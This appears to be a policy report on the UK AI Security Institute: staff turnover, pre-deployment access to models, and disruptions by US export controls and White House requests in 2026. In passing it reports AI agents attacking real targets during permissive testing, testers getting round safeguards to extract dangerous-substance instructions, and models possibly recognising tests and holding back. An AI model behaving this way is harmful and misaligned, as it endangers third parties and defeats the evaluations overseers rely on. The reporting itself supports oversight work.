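A testing body that hires well can still lose its expertise if people leave before their colleagues have learned what they know. AISI's turnover, the share of its staff who leave in a year, is hard to establish from outside. The public evidence includes counts of leavers for its whole parent department, job adverts in which AISI said how long it wanted recruits to stay, and a few publicly announced or described departures.

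### How long people stay

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department until the reorganisation of 2026, told a member of Parliament that about 100 people joined its payroll in the 2023/24 financial year and about 30 left, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. AISI was a small part of the department, so these figures are weak evidence about its researchers. They also exclude anyone not on the payroll, who may include people on loan to AISI from universities or companies.

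Some technical leaders elsewhere in the British government stay fairly long. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Director for Digital Strategy and Assurance* (2025) summarises figures showing a median tenure of 3.6 years in 24 senior digital and information jobs in central departments, compared with a civil service average of 2.5. But AI developers probably compete much less for these officials than for people who can test advanced models. Even AISI's first recruits, who arrived in mid-2023, had not served 3.6 years by the end of 2026.

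AISI's early contracts were short. In mid-2024 it sought two engineers for fixed terms or secondments of 18 to 24 months, and wanted them to stay for at least 12 months (DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024)). DSIT's *UX Engineer* offered a software interface designer 12 to 24 months. AISI later wanted at least some recruits to commit for longer. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* asked for a minimum of 24 months.

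If every employee left after exactly two years, a team of constant size would have to replace half its people each year. But AISI can renew contracts, and some of its leaders have stayed longer than two years. In June 2026, Chris Summerfield, one of the first two research leaders the team recruited, was still a research director, and AISI still listed Ian Hogarth as its chair.

AISI's June 2026 advert for its most senior research job, *Chief Research Officer*, set a minimum assignment of one year, though this was only an expectation and bound neither side. The person hired would help lead AISI and build "relationships, trust and credibility" with developers and foreign partners. Someone who stayed for only a year would leave just as those relationships became useful.

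Appointments at CAISI, in the United States, can last up to four years. Each departure is more serious because the team is small. One person is 5 per cent of a team of 20 but 1 per cent of a team of 100.

### Where people have gone

Geoffrey Irving is the clearest example of a senior researcher who joined and later left. When the British team began hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that it would ever get someone like Irving, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He agreed to join that December, started in April 2024, and was still chief scientist in June 2026. By November, AISI was calling him its former chief scientist.

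In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving said he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a non-profit for alignment research. He called AISI his favourite job so far and said he would continue to advise it. He was trying to recruit his successor, so he had a reason to emphasise the job's good parts. Still, he could presumably have earned far more at a developer than at a new non-profit.

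The table lists Irving and four other people who left full-time posts at the British or American body, apart from CAISI's directors.

| Person | Post at the testing body | Later work | Known link afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | Founding a non-profit for alignment research | Adviser to AISI |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, AISI | Part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution | Vice-chair of AISI |
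| Oliver Ilott | Director, AISI | Director general for emerging technology and AI, DSIT | Recruiting AISI's chief research officer in June 2026 |
| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser, AISI | Programme manager at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit | None known |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser, US AI Safety Institute | Stanford University; adviser on California's AI proposals | None known |

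None of the five went to work for a developer, although Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic. The list can't be used to estimate turnover or the share of leavers who join companies, because governments announce the moves of senior people and journalists interview them, while a young engineer can join a developer without public notice. It is also unclear where some senior people went. AISI calls the Oxford professor Yarin Gal a former research director, for example, but gives no date or reason for his departure.

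Staff may leave over promotion as well as pay. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures in the British government can frustrate staff. A testing body could fix that problem more cheaply than it could match the companies' salaries.

### Jade Leung's change of role

Jade Leung partly left AISI in August 2025, when the government made her the prime minister's AI adviser and she began dividing her time between AISI and Downing Street. As adviser, she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). AISI's technical work and the advice the prime minister received on AI therefore both depended partly on her.

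On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would step back from both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's current AI Taskforce. She would also take up the part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution.

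The government kept her strategic advice and her memory of how AISI had built its research programme, but gave up her daily supervision of the technical work. She can still tell a new director, for example, why the team chose one kind of test over another. The Cabinet Office didn't specify how much time she would spend on the new roles, so it is hard to tell how much of her knowledge remains available in practice.

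The handover also looks abrupt. The public announcement came a week before Leung stepped back, and the government said only that it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Officials may have known of her plans much earlier. But if the next adviser started after she had gone, the two could have worked together only through her new role in AISI.

AISI could still reach the prime minister, as its directors' letter to Andy Burnham two months later showed. Leung may have helped with the letter, but the directors signed it, which suggests that AISI's connection to Downing Street no longer depended on her holding both jobs.

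The change came during a wider turnover of AISI's leadership. Its chief scientist and chief technology officer both stopped working there full-time between June and November 2026. By the time the Business and Trade Committee wrote to Henry de Zoete in early September, he had also replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont.

### General and specific skills

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which are useful to any employer, from specific skills, which are useful only to the current one. He used the distinction to explain who pays for training and why some trained workers are easy to lose.

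Suppose a tester's work is worth £100,000 a year, and training that costs £20,000 would raise its value to £130,000. If the skill is general, other employers will then offer her £130,000. Her present employer must match that to keep her, so it never recovers the £20,000. Becker concluded that workers in a competitive market pay for general training themselves, by accepting wages below the value of their work while they learn.

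If the skill is specific to her employer, her work is still worth only £100,000 to anyone else. Her employer can pay her £115,000, more than she could earn elsewhere, and recover the cost of the training in 16 months. Both sides lose if she leaves, so both have a reason to want her to stay.

Most of the skills used in testing AI models are useful to other employers. Developers also need people who can design hard tests, find jailbreaks and measure what an agent can do. They can offer a government tester more money for much the same work, and AISI's pay scale prevents it from matching the offer. Releasing Inspect as free software probably makes AISI's staff even more mobile, since engineers who learn it there can use it elsewhere. It also helps AISI recruit people who already know the tool.

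Other knowledge is useful mainly inside government. An experienced tester knows which official to call about a dangerous finding and what a minister needs to understand before making a decision. Irving's account suggests that this kind of knowledge grows with time. He could use his general expertise in his first days, when he advised on the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. At first, about 80 per cent of his technical advising was on the narrow subject of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, about 80 per cent was on broader work across most of AISI's research teams. A successor from a company might match his technical skill but would still have to learn what all those teams were doing.

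Security clearances are also mostly specific to government work, although they can make a person more valuable to contractors that do secret work. They take a long time to replace. According to AISI's *Careers*, the two intermediate levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moved to Britain for an 18-month contract would therefore usually leave before becoming eligible for the secret parts of the work.

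Knowledge of confidential results from earlier tests is harder to place in Becker's categories. A tester who has examined unreleased models from several companies knows things about each company's models that its rivals would pay to learn. This knowledge stays specific to government work only as long as former staff keep it secret.

### Who gains when testers leave

On a pessimistic view of departures, the public pays to train people who then work for the companies that AISI is supposed to examine. A developer that hired an AISI tester would gain a skilled employee who knew how the government tests models. The developer could use that knowledge to prepare a model for particular tests without making it much safer. AISI would then have to replace some of its tests as well as the tester.

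The public's loss looks smaller under Becker's theory than this suggests. AISI's researchers accept far less than the companies would pay them, so in his terms they pay for part of their own training. Many also arrive with skills that someone else paid for. The government benefited, for example, from the experience Irving and Leung had gained at developers.

On the optimistic view, staff who leave take good practice with them, and some return. At the Constellation Institute, Wallich mentors researchers in Britain and the United States and manages a fellowship intended to make AI safety specialists easier to find and hire. AISI could later recruit some of them. Even a tester who joins a developer might improve the safeguards on a product that millions of people use.

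Irving's time in government also changed what he wanted to do next. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take", because companies pursue a fairly narrow range of approaches and independent organisations can try others. His non-profit may do work that AISI can use, but AISI will not be able to direct it.

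The named cases fit the optimistic view better, but they come from a small and unrepresentative group. Evidence that former staff return is also scarcer than evidence that they spread what they learned. Irving and Leung kept advisory links, which are useful but do not provide full-time staff to run the next test.

### Does the prospect of a company job affect oversight?

A tester who hopes to work for a developer might avoid embarrassing it, or might look harder for serious flaws because finding one is a good way to impress a future employer. Evidence from other public bodies supports both possibilities.

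Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues studied lawyers who brought civil cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their 2015 results mostly supported the idea that the prospect of private work made the lawyers more aggressive, because winning strong cases showed their skill. But in some further tests, they found signs of leniency where lawyers had more reason to seek favour with a future employer. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found clearer evidence of leniency at the US patent office, where examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

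Like success in the lawyers' work, breaking a model's safeguards shows technical skill. A developer that wants better safeguards has good reason to hire the person who defeated its old ones. Testers seem more likely to be lenient when they have to judge how serious a flaw is or whether a repair is good enough, because outsiders cannot easily check those judgements. AISI's testers also have less to offer a company than patent examiners do, since they cannot approve or block a product.

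Britain's Business Appointment Rules limit some of these conflicts. Former civil servants may need permission to take a new job, normally for a year after they leave if they were below the most senior grades. They may have to apply if they dealt with the new employer or saw its competitors' commercial secrets. Both conditions could easily apply to someone who had tested several companies' models. The government can require a waiting period or restrict what the person does in the new job.

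American federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect a company while they are negotiating a job with it. After leaving, they may not represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they played a substantial part. They may still take a job with the company and advise it behind the scenes. These rules cover obvious conflicts, but they can't stop a tester from thinking about future employers years before negotiations start.

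AISI has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams for alignment research. If a former AISI leader advised the institute while running an organisation in the same field, AISI would need to keep that person out of any decision about grants to that organisation.

### How to keep knowledge when people leave

Good records preserve some of what departing staff know. If a tester writes down how an attack worked and which variations failed, a successor can check the developer's fix without rediscovering the attack. AISI listed documentation and reproducibility among the duties of a research engineer it was recruiting in April 2026. Records are less useful for conveying how frank a developer's engineers are, or why a team abandoned an idea before testing it.

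Shared code keeps more of the practical knowledge in a usable form. A new engineer can run an old test in Inspect and see each step. But in 2024 AISI was also using custom software, and much of its engineers' work involved prototypes of new methods. Outsiders cannot maintain code that AISI has not released, so other AISI staff need to understand it before the people who wrote it leave.

Newcomers can learn much of the rest by working beside the person they are replacing. AISI advertised for a chief research officer while Irving was still chief scientist, which made some overlap between senior scientists possible. It also planned to keep a reserve list of good candidates for up to a year, which could shorten the gap if another suitable post became vacant.

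Having departing staff work alongside their successors takes more staff time when people stay for short periods. If each member of a 100-person team stayed two years, 50 would leave every year. Giving each successor three months with the person they were replacing would take 12.5 years of staff time annually, an eighth of the team's total. If people stayed four years, it would take half as much. A testing body that persuades people to stay longer can therefore prepare each replacement better.

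Secondments and loans between departments can keep knowledge in government after someone leaves AISI. A civil servant on loan to AISI later returns to another department with a better understanding of AI and contacts among the testers. Ilott's promotion had a similar effect, since his experience of running AISI remained useful in a more senior government job. In Becker's terms, such knowledge is specific to the government as a whole, so it keeps its value when staff move between departments.

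DSIT relied heavily on borrowed staff. Its *Accountability report* counted 180 people on loan to the core department at the end of March 2025, and 68 DSIT employees on loan elsewhere. Most of the 180 were on longer-term loans, but DSIT held no central information on how long its loans were likely to last. It therefore could not have worked out from central records how much borrowed expertise it would lose in the following year, though managers presumably knew when their own staff were due to leave.

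## How pre-deployment access works and who can withdraw it

Even a fully staffed testing body needs models to test. In Britain and the United States, developers supply them voluntarily, and the terms vary so much that "pre-deployment access" can mean a month with an unprotected model or a few days with the version that customers will buy. Events in 2026 showed that others besides the developers can also stop this access.

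### What testers receive

The earlier access begins, the more a developer can do with the findings. It can change the model itself during training, but in the last week before a launch it can usually only adjust the safeguards or postpone the release. The 30 days in the American executive order of June 2026 are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham that companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so even 30 days may come late in a model's life.

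Testers also need to be able to use the model enough in the time they have. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete AISI's Zero Energy exercise once, so ten attempts one after another would take more than two days. Testers can run all ten at once only if the developer provides enough computing power.

Testers usually reach an unreleased model through an API, a connection over which they send prompts and receive answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. This protects the developer's most valuable files from theft. The developer can also end access in seconds and may be able to read the testers' prompts unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. Some prompts contain secret information, for example about weapons, which helps explain why CAISI's agreements allow for work in classified settings.

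A version without safeguards shows most clearly what a model can do, but it is also riskier to share. In July 2026, agents attacked real targets while the AI Security Institute was testing them under "deliberately permissive conditions". A developer may therefore have safety reasons, as well as commercial ones, to be careful about who receives a model without safeguards.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. Testers who can read the full reasoning have a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it recognised the test and held back. People testing a company's safeguards also save time if they know how its filters work.

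In 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, testers could usually only send prompts and study the answers. By September 2025, at least some had much more access. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact and frequent technical sessions during critical phases. Anthropic found that outside teams discovered more complex weaknesses when they worked with it over a long period than in a single evaluation. If so, a team that misses one model also falls behind on the next. Anthropic was describing its own partnership, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many weaknesses outsiders could find.

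Governments have disclosed little about who may publish the results. AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. NIST's announcement of its 2026 agreements does not cover whether a developer can also block a report.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two sides intend to do but usually has no legal force. According to MeriTalk, the memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on the models' abilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks.

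The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and from the start they planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic joint feedback. FedScoop's *OpenAI Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that the British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. Later in 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. At that stage American officials treated British access as helpful to their own work.

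In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs". CAISI therefore had arrangements with five developers, and Meta was not among those named.

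Only an outline of the new terms is public. They cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and other research. Evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. NIST also described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with developments in AI. That flexibility should help testers when a new kind of model appears, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant company to interpret the terms narrowly.

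CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations suggests that the agreements produced regular work. But NIST gave the total just after describing pre-release tests, post-release assessments and other research, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations took place early enough to affect a launch.

### British promises and memoranda

Britain's arrangements began with public promises. In June 2023 the prime minister announced that three companies would give his new team deep access to their models. At Bletchley Park that November, governments and leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing, including before release, but their statement gave no timetable and no list of models. When reports appeared in 2024 that most of the major developers had not given AISI the early access it wanted, there was no agreed text to judge them against.

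AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, so at least one company was giving it pre-release access by then. The government later put more of its relationships in writing, signing memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI also has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, under which the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas for joint safety projects.

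The government's memoranda also cover matters such as the use of AI in public services. A company therefore has something to lose if it falls out with the government, as does a government that has come to rely on the company's products. The memoranda are voluntary and do not let Britain demand a particular model. AISI therefore could not cite a right to test models when it needed to defend its position in September 2026. Its letter to a parliamentary committee referred instead to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

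### The European Union's power to demand a model

The European Commission has had such a right since 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. Article 92 of the Act lets it request access to a model for an evaluation, through an API or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request and set a deadline. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

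The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The AI Office, which would handle the evaluation, may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards. The drafters of the law therefore expected the Office to need outside expertise and some cooperation from developers even when it could compel access.

The power is strong, but it does not quite give the Commission a right to test models before deployment. The Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market, so the Commission's clearest opportunity to test a model comes after release. It should hear about the most advanced models earlier, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's criteria for systemic risk. Signatories of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have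 also promised to send the AI Office a report on each such model's risks by the time of release. The power probably does not cover a model that a company offers only to American organisations.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 in the first four months. This is weak evidence about the power's value, since the Commission would usually ask for documents first and need not announce an investigation. Companies may also cooperate more readily because they know it could compel them. But no public case yet shows whether the AI Office can get a useful version of a model from an unwilling developer, or learn much from it.

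### The export controls of June 2026

The first clear interruption of 2026 came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same underlying abilities but different safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the ban covered even foreign employees of American AI companies. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

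British peers discussed the episode four days later. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one of them says that President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The government minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before their launch, as "one of only a handful of organisations" with access. The controls could not remove those findings, but they could stop AISI's British staff from running new tests or checking a fix, and AISI had no legal means to object.

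Another peer said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that might let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. He asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch. The minister neither confirmed nor disputed his account of the weaknesses. She replied that the government had advised companies about the risks, and repeated its position that existing regulators should manage them. If the peer was right, AISI had the access it needed to test the models but could not stop their release.

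Some security specialists argued that the export controls were counterproductive because limiting access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). According to Minval Politika, the European Commission responded that security is a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission could do little more than protest, because its own enforcement powers had not yet begun and an American order would have been an obstacle even if they had.

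The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had offered tighter safeguards and expanded early access for the American government, among other things, to end the dispute, according to a summary in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The American government thus had better access than before. Britain regained its access fairly quickly, since AISI's cyber exercise at the end of July included Mythos 5.

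### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos models with selected organisations. AISI did not get to test this version, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Some accounts confuse the models. IT Pro, for example, reported that AISI received Mythos 5 in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out in June.

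AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in his September letter, but the reason for it is not well established. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to a set of American organisations. The company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. This suggests that Washington had some say in who received the model but does not confirm that it excluded AISI. Some British officials suspected that it had, according to a government source whom Minval Politika cites from the Financial Times, but they had no confirmation at the time.

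Britain's AISI had suspended its own tests of Mythos in August, after the model attacked real targets, and it is unclear whether the tests had resumed by 1 September. There is no public evidence that the suspension influenced Anthropic.

In the same period, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as the Cabinet Office and de Zoete both confirmed. So developers in the same country were treating AISI differently within days of each other. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes de Zoete as arguing that AISI's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". He had a point about abilities, because leading developers' models tend to improve at similar times, and ministers would have learned from a test of Astra roughly what the newest models could do. But safeguards differ from company to company,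 so AISI would learn very little about Anthropic's by testing OpenAI's.

MPs had begun to question the voluntary system before the missing test became public. On 4 September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She was concerned about the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Five days later, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only the US government would review advanced AI.

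### The reported White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American testers had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources only as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with its partners.

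A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is more credible because sources in both governments described it and Britain had no interest in publicizing its own loss. But no one confirmed it on the record. The British government said only that AISI was still working closely with the American government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

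Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly linked the request to these launches and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Kelly may be right, but neither company nor AISI has confirmed which of the three models AISI missed. If it missed all three, it could still have tested the public versions from 22 September, although probably with their safeguards on and too late to influence their launch.

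The senior official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of Astra fits that claim only if American testers had already finished testing the model. AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June fit less well, because the Commerce Department objected to those models only after they were on sale. The policy was probably newer than the official implied, or had exceptions.

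Both companies had good reason to treat the new request as close to an instruction, although it had no legal force and they could in theory have refused it. Anthropic had lost two products to an order from the same government three months earlier, and OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Access since October

The interruption seems to have been brief. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, and said the British government had spent several weeks working with the American government and the developers to "retain access" before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House changed its position after Narayan lobbied it. Narayan's words are consistent with this, but he did not describe an American decision. Ministers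 never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the companies in the reported request, so his example does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI had resumed. The evidence for OpenAI is better, because on 1 December AISI reported how GPT-6.2 Astra had performed on its hardest cyber test. The evidence for Anthropic is an official assurance that names no model. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister wrote on 3 December that AISI had strong relationships with developers "including Anthropic" and was still testing the most capable models before deployment.

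That answer responded to an MP's question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. According to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a six-week delay to the next stage of the model's development to make it safer. The delay could give testers more time, but the minister did not make clear whether AISI was using it.

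If access to Mythos 5.1 returned by 12 October, AISI had gone 41 days without it. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 22 per cent in 41 days (2^(41/143) ≈ 1.22). That gap would leave testers somewhat out of date, but their methods would still work. The June controls would add as many as 18 days, so AISI would have been without Anthropic's strongest released model for up to 59 days, or about a sixth of the year.

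In 2026 access stopped and started, whereas in the earlier worked example it was lost for good. The staff depended on access, but they probably also helped it to recover, because a team that stayed together could resume work each time. Narayan would have had a weaker case to put to the American government if AISI's testers had left during the summer.

In October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic also made new promises to the business committee about how they would react if AISI or the British intelligence services found a model dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company could halt a model's training or deployment. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both warned that they do not fully control models running on other companies'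 computers. The companies would still judge the evidence themselves, and AISI would need access to collect it.

### Who can end access and what they would lose

Three parties can end a testing body's access: the developer, the developer's home government, and the government that runs the testing body. AISI encountered an example of each in 2026, although Anthropic's reasons in September remain uncertain.

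| Who | How they can end access | What happened in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Does not offer a model, or switches off the connection | Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 |
| Developer's home government | Imposes export controls, or asks the company to hold a model back | Controls in June; a reported request in September |
| Government that runs the testing body | Closes it, cuts its budget or suspends its tests | AISI suspended its tests of Mythos after the July incident |

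A developer that withdraws loses skilled testers whom it does not have to pay. Those with secret knowledge of weapons would be hard to replace, and a new outside team would take time to learn the developer's systems. Withdrawing also strengthens the case for compulsory testing, though this may matter little to any one company, since a law would apply to its competitors too. But withdrawing saves time before a launch and lowers the risk that a valuable secret leaks. A company that has many other evaluators, or expects AISI to find something embarrassing, might well decide that it gains more by withdrawing.

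The American government's main gain is time to protect its own networks before other countries see a model. Its loss is larger than it may look, because Britain's testing body, AISI, is much bigger than its American counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several flaws that AISI found in their models, which American customers use. If AISI cannot look for such flaws before a launch, Americans are more likely to buy products that still contain them. CAISI could do the work instead, but it would need more money and staff to replace AISI fully.

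Repeated interruptions would also encourage allies to look for alternatives. In June Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that restrictions would happen again, and proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds instead of billions. The minister replied cautiously that she would take up the proposal with her department, according to Hansard. She preferred to build strength in parts of the industry that other countries depend on, such as AI hardware. Either approach would take years, so neither gives Britain much leverage over the next model. A cheap British model also would not help AISI examine an American one.

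Britain would lose more than any other party by ending the arrangement. It would lose access to unreleased models, and its best testers would have less reason to stay. A brief suspension would do much less harm. AISI's pause in August may even have protected its access in the long run, since developers need to believe that an unprotected model is safe with it.

A developer or the White House can stop the tests with little immediate harm to itself, while Britain is worse off at once. This probably explains why the British government pursued the matter for weeks, in talks that The Tribune reports took place at Dumfries House in Scotland and the UN General Assembly in New York, and why its public statements criticised neither the White House nor Anthropic.

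### Would a legal right be worth more?

A legal right to access clearly helps when a developer refuses for its own reasons. AISI can only ask again or complain, whereas the Commission can set a deadline and impose a fine. With such a right, testers would also not have to keep each company happy, and they would have a standard for judging whether a company had done enough.

Access would be worth much less without skilled staff. Officials have to know which version of a model to request and what to try on it, because a developer could satisfy a vague request with a version from which they would learn almost nothing. The outside experts whom the AI Act allows would also need direction from knowledgeable staff, as would experts borrowed for a crisis. AISI's team had no legal powers, but it found weaknesses in models that their developers had already tested. A body without testers would probably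 have found none of them, even with full legal powers.

Lack of cooperation does less damage, because a law can compel some of what a cooperative company would volunteer, such as documents, source code and a version of the model without safeguards. A law is less likely to produce a quick explanation of an odd result, or a warning that the testers are looking in the wrong place. A company that resented the inspection could answer every question accurately and offer nothing else. But legal powers and cooperation can coexist. Bank supervisors have extensive legal rights to information and also talk to banks constantly, and the banks keep talking partly because they know the supervisors could insist.

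Parliament may get little by requesting information from an AI company. METR, an American non-profit, wrote a report in October 2026 on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but the public version was redacted. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of the business committee, Liam Byrne, noted that Anthropic had declined to give MPs the full text because its competitors could learn from the redacted parts. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If he gets it, the committee will still need someone to judge the technical detail, and AISI's staff are the obvious choice.

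The greater difficulty for Britain is that a legal right of access binds the developer but not the developer's government. The American government caused the June interruption and, if the unnamed officials are right, the September one too. A British access law would not have overridden American export controls. It might have helped Anthropic resist an informal request, because the company could have told the White House that complying would break British law. But it might equally have led Anthropic to keep the model out of Britain. The law would probably have been more useful in early 2024, when developers were reportedly declining to share their models with AISI and Washington had not told them to refuse.

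## Changes of government in the United States

A Democratic administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and a Republican one inherited it fourteen months later. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal President Biden's main order on AI, so the election put the institute at more risk than most small agencies. The institute kept its budget, its testing work and its agreements with developers through the change of government. The worst disruption came more than a year later under the same Republican president, when the institute had three heads in four months and lost its freedom to publish.

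### From Biden to Trump

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training and safety tests of their largest models. The institute's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order and stayed in force. These voluntary agreements outlasted the compulsory reporting, but the reporting requirement rested on a presidential order, which the next president could cancel alone, and an act of Congress would have been harder to remove.

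Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, about a year after her appointment. She had come from Biden's economic policy staff, so the new administration would probably have wanted to replace her anyway.

Staff cuts at NIST, the institute's parent agency, looked more dangerous. Axios reported that February that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, most of them on probation, when federal employees are easiest to fire. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its recruits would still have been on probation. NIST reportedly dismissed fewer than 100 people agency-wide in the first round, and it is unclear how many of them, if any, worked on AI testing. The institute had just over 20 staff later in 2025, but there is no reliable count from before the cuts to show how many it had lost.

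At least one senior expert stayed. Paul Christiano joined as head of AI safety in 2024, under Biden, and Transformer still listed him in that post in July 2026, eighteen months into the new administration.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". He made the center the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and also gave it the task of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST had already begun to change its language by March, when Wired reported that it had removed the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside research partners.

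The center's tests changed less than the language used to describe its work. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the center permanent, said in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He had a reason to play down the differences, since he needed votes from both parties. But the center did keep testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, which had been part of its work under Biden. Research on fairness was probably a bigger loss than any change to the tests.

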